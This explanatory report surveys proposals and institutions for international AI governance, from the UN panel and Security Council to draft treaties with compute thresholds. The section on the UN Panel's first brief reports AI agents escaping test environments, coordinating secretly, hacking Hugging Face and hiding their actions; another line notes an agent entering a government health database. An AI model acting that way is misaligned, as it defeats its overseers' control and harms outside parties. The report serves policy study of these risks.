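# Global, participatory and reciprocal-trust models of AI governance: what they would require and why they are hard to establish

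## What do global, participatory and reciprocal-trust governance of AI mean?

AI governance is the body of rules, institutions and procedures that shape how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train them. Some people want many states to agree on common rules. Others want the people whom AI affects to have a real part in decisions about it. Others think that rivals, above all the United States and China, could accept limits if each had good reason to expect the other to keep them. The same people often hold all three views, so the ideas tend to be treated as one, but they address different problems, and a government can adopt any one of them without the others.

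### Who decides now

Companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI, including what to train, how fast to go, which tests to run and when to release. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index survey. American developers made 59 of the year's notable models and Chinese developers made 35. Outsiders can see less of this work than before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their largest systems. Developers released 80 of the year's 95 most notable models without their training code, according to SiliconANGLE's (2026) report on the same survey.

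In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the US developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic chose to take that step on its own, but the rest of the plan requires others to cooperate. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of improvement, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

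That support can come only from the states where the companies are based. Those governments can require tests, restrict releases and impose export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying goods, software or services abroad. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to help gain time for safety work (Pielemeier, 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*). The companies also influence the government. Industry's share of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, according to SiliconANGLE.

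Both depend on the suppliers of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Anyone who can withhold these chips has a large influence over who can train a frontier model, though a chip supplier has no say over what a model may tell its users.

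### Three models and the problems they address

**Global governance** means rules, institutions and procedures for AI that many states agree among themselves, binding or not. It addresses harms and races that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that if only one state makes its developers careful, it weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards of everyone else's systems. The problem is worse now that groups without a state or a large data centre can use capable models, which is why Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) treats cooperation between states as a necessity. Companies have a stake too, because an AI disaster could threaten the whole industry's future regardless of where it happened or who caused it (Harack, *AI Verification*, 2026).

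How many states need to take part depends on the harm. An agreement between two leaders could end a race between them, but preventing a danger that any competent developer could create would require nearly every state. The United Nations now runs a dialogue on AI governance in which all states participate on formally equal terms. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that the inclusiveness that makes any such forum legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder to reach.

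**Participatory governance** means arrangements that give affected people, beyond officials and companies, a structured part in decisions. It addresses the problem of legitimacy, which is whether the people who live under a decision have reason to accept that those who made it were entitled to. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's plan on these grounds. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but is concerned about who would be in charge, since Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its head proposed how to regulate it. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere and right about the risks. Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of going slower.

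The gap is wider across borders. Institutions in a handful of countries develop, evaluate and govern the most influential models, while the societies that use them often have little influence over the standards, as the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* observes. Even the critics of the present order are scattered. Pielemeier compared four open letters on AI oversight from July to October 2026 and found similar worries in all four but few shared signatories. The 84 people and organisations behind one letter came mainly from outside the rich countries where frontier developers are based. That letter had by far the widest agenda, covering human rights and inequality as well as oversight.

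Structured participation in a decision requires more than signing a letter. Someone has to settle in advance who takes part, what evidence they hear and what officials must do with the result. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation built into international AI governance, and wants local decisions about AI to draw on everyone they affect. It is less clear whether the wider public wants this. In polling reported by SiliconANGLE, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI properly, compared with 53% of people in the European Union and 27% in China. Low trust in officials is a reason to look for something better, but it doesn't show that people would trust an assembly more.

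**Reciprocal trust** addresses the fear that others will cheat. A government may be persuaded that a limit on AI is wise and still decline to impose it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see rivals behaving similarly, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) rests on the same premise about the major powers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check it.

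The term "reciprocal trust" has no settled definition. Korsgaard, in *Reciprocal Trust*, a chapter in a management handbook, treats it as a self-reinforcing process between two people, each willing to be vulnerable because each expects good things of the other. This is a demanding standard for rival states. *Trust by Design?*, a paper on military AI, replaces the willingness to be vulnerable with "assured reliance", backed by clear claims, evidence and accountability. A workable definition for AI governance, closer to the military paper's, is that reciprocal trust exists when each party accepts limits because it has grounds to expect the others to keep theirs. Those grounds might come from inspection, a long record of kept promises, or the fact that the other side would lose by cheating.

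### Trust, verification and goodwill

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), an arms control handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that the parties must then judge what the evidence shows. In AI, the evidence might concern how a developer trained a model, what the model can do, or whether anyone tested it properly, according to a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

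Trust is an attitude, and philosophers usually hold that it involves accepting some risk, since a guarantee would make trust unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* concludes that, past a certain point, the more one party monitors another, the less it trusts them. On this view, an agreement that relies heavily on inspectors is a substitute for trust. Some engineers would welcome such a substitute. After Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance in 2013, the computer industry turned to "zero-trust" designs, in which every user and device must keep proving its identity, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI.

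UNIDIR is more hopeful, suggesting that successful verification may increase trust between the parties more generally. The two views can be reconciled, because no system of checks catches everything. A party to an agreement relies on evidence for what the checks cover and on trust for what they miss. Trust can also be limited to particular actions. The political theorist Russell Hardin describes it as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. One government can trust another to report its largest training runs and distrust it about nearly everything else.

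The philosopher Annette Baier argued that goodwill distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock can only be disappointed when it fails, but someone who trusted a friend's goodwill can feel betrayed. Critics answer that people trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest instead. In his account, B is trustworthy if B wants the relationship with A to continue and therefore takes A's interests into account. Andornino and Caffarena (2024) build on this idea in their study of mistrust between the United States and China.

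The standard objection to Hardin is that self-interest produces only reliability. For example, an employer may treat staff well for reasons that would appal them if they knew. This is a serious fault in the theory when it is applied to friends or colleagues, but reliability is most of what rival powers want from each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement of this kind, in which states use AI chips with added hardware to prove they are following the rules. Each state would comply because it expects the others to retaliate if it stops, not because the chips enforce the rules. The others would most likely retaliate by ceasing to comply themselves, which would leave everyone in more danger. The agreement does not require the states to wish each other well, but each must keep caring about that danger.

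### From treaty to pledge

Any of the three models can take a stronger or weaker legal form. A treaty binds the states that join it, so a party that breaks it violates international law. A binding treaty can still be ineffective, because it may include no way to verify compliance. UNIDIR also stresses that verification cannot cover states that have not joined the treaty or replace enforcement.

A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend. A government that breaks one damages its reputation but can't be taken to court for it. The Bletchley Declaration, from the 2023 AI summit in the United Kingdom, is an example. A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law, a contract or a large customer requires it, but standards allow people in different countries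 to compare results. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, includes developing them in its principle on international cooperation. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company or state makes and can later withdraw. Examples include Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators and a company's agreement to follow the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of large economies published.

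The weaker forms sometimes become stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic has already taken towards them voluntarily. One of the letters in Pielemeier's comparison calls for a similar progression, in which the conditions for credible outside evaluation are first standardised, then codified and enforced. So far the weaker forms are more common. According to the Atlantic Council article, governments and international bodies keep issuing principles, but nobody has settled who is responsible for making them work.

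### One rule, three versions

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei urged the US government in June 2026 to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

A hundred states could put that rule in a treaty. If diplomats negotiated the text in private and company engineers wrote the tests, governance would be global, but the public would have no part in it. Or a single country could convene a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, such as which dangers the tests should cover and how much risk to tolerate. The legislature might then turn their advice into law. This would be participatory but not global, because a developer in a neighbouring country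 could still release an untested model that people everywhere then used.

The United States and China could also make the rule a bargain between themselves, with each testing its models on condition that the other does so and can show it. That would be reciprocal trust, and the two governments could have good reasons to keep it closed to everyone else. Harack explains that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a developer who sees the questions beforehand can train a model to pass them while defeating their purpose. Some of the secrecy that makes the results believable to the two governments would therefore prevent their own citizens and every other country from judging those results. The public could still help decide which risks matter and where to set the pass mark, since neither requires seeing the questions, but only if the two governments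 chose to ask.

### The case against

Some people would rather have none of these models. Tests, negotiations and public deliberation take time, and if AI can speed up cures, as Amodei believes, the delay will harm people who needed them sooner. A country that holds back may also hand the lead to authoritarian states, and one that negotiates global rules has to write them with those states. Campion, in *Culture as a Tool for Trustworthy AI*, notes that countries have an interest in building their own norms into shared principles and discusses China's efforts in the same passage, but having that interest doesn't mean a country will control the rules. Enforcement would also concentrate power in a body able to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges how hard it would be to find one that all the major powers would trust.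 Inside a country, strict rules may entrench the firms that can afford them, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting this. Rules can also reassure people without protecting them. UNIDIR warns that a cheating state may use inspections to appear compliant, although it considers such cases relatively rare. And international cooperation may be unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows that the United States might instead preserve its lead with strong export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

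## What have international bodies on AI been able to do so far?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But most international bodies that deal with AI can only study it, discuss it or make recommendations. The two exceptions are the UN Security Council, which can give orders to states unless one of its five permanent members blocks them, and the Council of Europe, which has a treaty that can bind the states that ratify it.

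Until recently, most countries had no part in these efforts. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them, and only the G7 members had joined all seven. The UN has since set up a forum open to every state, but influence has widened less than access. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its first report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them.

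### The UN Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, without a vote, through a resolution that also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The first members, whose term began in February 2026, include two Americans and two Chinese nationals. The Panel elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

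The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research, excluding military matters. It must give the Assembly one report a year that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, and it may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. The resolution gives it no right to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand a document. It therefore depends on what companies, governments and academics choose to publish, and frontier developers have been publishing less.

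Within these limits, the Panel has worked quickly. It first met on March 3, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and Le Poidevin of Reuters reported the release of its preliminary report on July 1. The report's central finding is that governments need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but the evidence may come too late to act on. The Panel calls this an evidence dilemma. It also counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that few come with any measure of whether they work. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

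The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was published on September 21, 2026. It examined an incident that July in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel thought the obvious lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

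About two months after a serious incident, governments that could never have investigated it themselves had an account of it from scientists from every region. This may be the most useful thing any of the new UN bodies has done. A later brief, described in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is aimed more at countries that will never train a frontier model. It finds that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that safety protections are easier to get around in some languages with little training data. Countries can use test sets developed with native speakers to check how a system performs in their own languages.

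The Panel's influence depends entirely on its credibility. UN officials provide its secretariat but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. The Panel's funding is more open to criticism. The Assembly asked for the secretariat to run within existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions, including from the private sector, provided they are made public. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The founding resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts but does not disqualify them for having one. None of this makes the findings wrong, and the September brief was unflattering to OpenAI, but governments that dislike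 a future report now have a reason to dismiss it.

### The Global Dialogue

Every state can take part in the Global Dialogue, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. It meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its founding resolution describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. It can't adopt rules, and its main written product is a summary by its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

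The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, the session was far broader than any earlier meeting on the subject.

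It is less clear what the participants agreed on. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on September 8. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Few governments would dispute either point, and a co-chairs' summary does not bind even those that agree with it.

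*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, looks for signs of firmer commitments in the national statements and reports a clear split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan's. The article also found very little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. It identified one subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, access to AI technology together with the ability to govern its use.

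That would matter a great deal to the countries concerned, but it would do little about the cross-border dangers that make global governance seem necessary. A state might gain computing power and trained staff through the UN and still have no say over whether a developer abroad tests its next model properly.

The second session, due in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue. At that review, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, states may also decide whether the two bodies continue. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the months before the New York session will determine whether broad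 participation produces any common political understanding.

### The Security Council

Unlike the Dialogue, the 15-member Security Council can impose legal obligations on every state under the UN Charter when it finds a threat to international peace, and it can back them with sanctions. These measures require nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can therefore each block any measure aimed at their own developers.

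The UN Security Council did not hold a formal meeting on AI until July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened one, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On September 23, 2026, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France justified bringing the subject to the Council by arguing that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, which brings it within the Council's responsibility for security.

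Bengio and the heads of three AI companies spoke. Their requests were fairly specific and overlapped a good deal, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure.
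- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify commitments, common tests, and notification of incidents that matter to global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company the agents had attacked, suggested making companies share the full record of what an agent did.

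All four asked for better reporting of incidents. This is a modest request by the standards of arms control, and it would not require anyone to slow down. On the same day, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, which showed the need for such reporting.

The Council's members were much further apart than its guests. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20 in 2027, while the United States rejected any new global governance structure. Russia's representative argued that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language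 report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). While two permanent members hold these positions, the Council's power to make binding decisions is of little practical use.

At the meeting, the heads of the leading companies said, in front of the governments that could regulate them, that they wanted international standards. Secretary-General António Guterres returned to the subject in the Council on November 24. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He wanted states to use the Panel and the Dialogue to achieve this. Neither body has the authority to set a baseline or oversee a company, so states would have to give them new powers or create another institution.

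### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first international treaty on AI meant to bind its parties. States outside Europe can join, and several, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped negotiate it and signed it.

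The treaty binds only states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it had not entered into force.

The convention requires parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess its risks, and to give people a way to challenge serious harm. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each party may choose between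 applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

These exemptions exclude much of what worries people about frontier AI. A model can be dangerous while its developer is still testing it, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and whether the convention covers such a case depends on how a party interprets the exception for testing. A conference of the parties will discuss how states carry out their duties, but the convention provides for no inspectors or penalties. It is better suited to protecting people from unfair automated decisions than to restraining a race between developers.

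### The summits and the safety institutes

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on extreme risks. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising those risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below those levels. Further summits took place in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The official names changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi, and the agenda widened to investment, access and development. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

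The summits have no treaty, permanent staff or fixed membership. The host invites the guests and sets the agenda, and states can decline to sign the final statement, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. This informality made it easier to bring companies and rival governments together at short notice, but it also means nobody is responsible for checking whether companies kept the promises they made at earlier summits.

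One lasting result of the AI summits is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by Bengio. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* says that governments announced the report at Bletchley and were inspired by the UN's climate panel. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Bengio told ministers at the New Delhi summit that the rapid rise of autonomous agents was a notable change since the previous edition. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, which produces a second international scientific report on AI. The older report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN Panel also covers development, culture and the economy and answers to a body in which every state has a vote.

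The network of AI safety institutes connects government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and have tested models together, including in several languages. They can't require a developer to hand over a model, since that power would have to come from national law. China is not a member, so the network cannot settle how both leading AI powers should test their systems.

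The Panel's July report describes the summits, the network and similar venues as thematic, partial and ad hoc. It suggests that a UN platform could host an ongoing discussion among developers, governments and scientists. The Panel has an obvious interest in a larger UN role, but its description of the existing venues is fair.

### Substitute or first step?

This record can be read as talk in place of governance. No developer has had to delay a model, give access to a laboratory or report an incident because one of these bodies ordered it to. Meetings also let a government appear active, since a minister can endorse "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in Geneva without changing any law at home. The Panel itself warns that governance without effective measurement risks becoming symbolic.

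However, talk is a substitute for stronger action only if governments are using it to avoid steps they would otherwise take, and there is little sign of that. At the Security Council, states disagreed about whether to have global rules at all, and they would still disagree if nobody held another summit. The claim that talk is a substitute is more convincing for states that say they want binding rules. They could already be drafting common testing requirements among themselves, but they may find it more comfortable to wait for a universal agreement.

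The more hopeful view is that shared evidence and regular meetings come first and lead to obligations later. Its best example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. The IPCC does no original research and, like the AI panel, may not prescribe policy. It published its first assessment in 1990. That December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty, and governments adopted one in May 1992. The treaty contained no binding cuts in emissions, but it created the annual conferences that later produced the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The IPCC also wrote the methods that countries use to count their emissions, which makes their reports comparable.

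This shows that a scientific body without powers can help to start a legal regime. Governments also had to give negotiators a mandate to write a treaty, which they did within months of the first assessment. The AI panel has delivered its first report, but the Dialogue's mandate goes no further than common understandings.

Climate scientists also had an advantage that the AI panel lacks, because anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air without a company's permission. The company that trains a frontier model holds the best evidence about it. Shared methods for measuring AI are also at an early stage, and the network of institutes is doing most of this work, outside the UN and without China.

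Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow and sometimes weakens the text, but a government that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to reject it later. The AI panel's members don't need anyone's approval, so they could publish a brief on a current controversy within weeks, but no government has accepted what they wrote. Council on Foreign Relations fellow Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a fragile balance between scientists' need for freedom from political influence and governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities.

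Speed is the most serious difference. An IPCC assessment takes between five and seven years. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would increase several hundredfold even at the slower rate. Annual reports and quick briefs provide evidence sooner, but they don't speed up negotiations. The climate negotiations took 23 years to go from the first treaty to the Paris Agreement, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still more than 50% above their 1990 level.

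The IPCC's record therefore supports keeping the Panel but is a poor argument for relying on it. Shared evidence probably makes a later agreement easier to reach, and a common system for reporting incidents would be a sensible first step, since the companies have already asked for one. But the climate record gives no reason to expect that evidence alone will persuade the states with the most to lose, or persuade them in time.

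## What would a binding international agreement have to contain?

An agreement that could stop a developer from training a dangerous model would have to settle many questions that existing bodies leave open. It would have to define what it regulates and when its rules apply, give states duties, and set up a governing body with voting rules and a budget. It would also have to offer states something in return and include procedures for handling cheating, updating rules and withdrawing. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023, and three of them cover most of the choices. One allows frontier training under certain conditions, another shuts badly regulated countries out of the AI market, and the third stops frontier training altogether.

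### Three proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute. A developer above the threshold would have to let an institute or another public body examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's government would have to ensure that the work paused. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much compute each one used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

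*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would license civilian frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres, following international standards. The suggested starting point for licensing models is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. The organisation would check that a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. National trade laws would make the scheme binding, so it could begin without a treaty. This would help in countries where the legislature must approve treaties, as the Senate must in the US.

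The third proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that thinks building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon could lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement in fifteen articles. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Developers may use up to 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further. Within 120 days, states must also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, and Scher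 and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

| | Scholefield and colleagues | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian and military training | Civilian training, deployment and data centres | Training, chips and research |
| Run by | Network of safety institutes | New organisation, with national regulators | Council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
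| Voting | Not specified | Several options | Both council members must agree |
| Benefits for members | Suggested as an incentive | Market access, safe technology, monitoring services | Supervised use of chips |
| Response to a breach | Home government pauses the model | Loss of certification and trade | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Exit | Not specified | Loss of certification and trade | A year's notice and the surrender of chips |

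### Training, deployment, chips or outcomes

Training rules can take effect before a dangerous model exists, and they apply to the few companies that can afford very large training runs. Deployment rules let a regulator judge how people will actually use a model, but they come too late if someone steals the model before release or if it causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Running a model also takes much less compute than training it, so many more people could misuse a stolen copy than could have trained the original.

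Chips are easier to control than either, because they are physical objects and a handful of companies make them. But a rule about chips restricts harmless work along with dangerous work unless someone also checks what the chips are used for.

An agreement could instead regulate outcomes by making developers liable for the harm their models cause. This rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, and it doesn't restrict safe work. But liability is little use against a catastrophe that no company could pay for, which is a good reason to combine it with licences, as Trager and colleagues do.

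The halt treaty shows how hard it is to define a ban by an outcome. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

The draft concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now outdated, because leading developers give AI a growing share of their own research. An agreement signed today would probably also have to control some uses of existing models, which the draft describes as harder and more invasive.

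### A threshold that goes out of date

Most proposals use training compute as the trigger because capability tends to rise with it and a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for its strictest category of general-purpose models.

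A numerical trigger would also be new to most countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers middle powers, which are states with diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI, but only the EU and South Korea include a number in the definition. The others rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces.

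A fixed compute threshold also weakens over time. Suppose that a rule applies from 10^26 FLOP, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, which is roughly the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. After *t* years, a model as capable as the ones the rule was written for needs 10^26 ÷ 3^*t* FLOP, which is 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The rule would still cover the largest training runs, but after two years a developer could train a model as dangerous as those the drafters had in mind with a ninth of the original compute, and would not have to report it.

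The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold every year. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give an international agency the power to do this. The regulator needs to know how efficient the best algorithms are. Companies prefer to keep this secret, but Trager and colleagues point out that the regulator could estimate it from the compute a model used and its test scores. Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone delivered roughly two years' worth of improvement.

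As the threshold falls, the agreement also covers more people. By the halt treaty's figures, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could train it in a week. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

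The halt treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track. But they concede that a small team could pursue a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware without attracting attention. The ban would therefore be weakest against the discoveries that could most damage the treaty.

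Testing what models can do deals with the danger more directly, but it requires an existing model, and the science is immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can change the result, and that the UK's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Experts also disagree about what a result proves. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model which can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon, and he wants tests clear enough to persuade governments to act. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that their models are safe. Because the evidence will often be limited, a treaty's choice between these positions could decide most of its hard cases.

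A third remedy is to regulate the developer, by requiring good security and risk management across all its work. A company can't escape such a rule by finding better algorithms, and other dangerous industries have long used audits of this kind. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and the rule may miss a newcomer with a cheap method. The rule also needs a test for which developers it covers, and Trager and colleagues use compute for that too. The conditional treaty's combination looks the most practical. It uses compute to determine who must submit to scrutiny, and uses tests and audits to determine whether they may continue.

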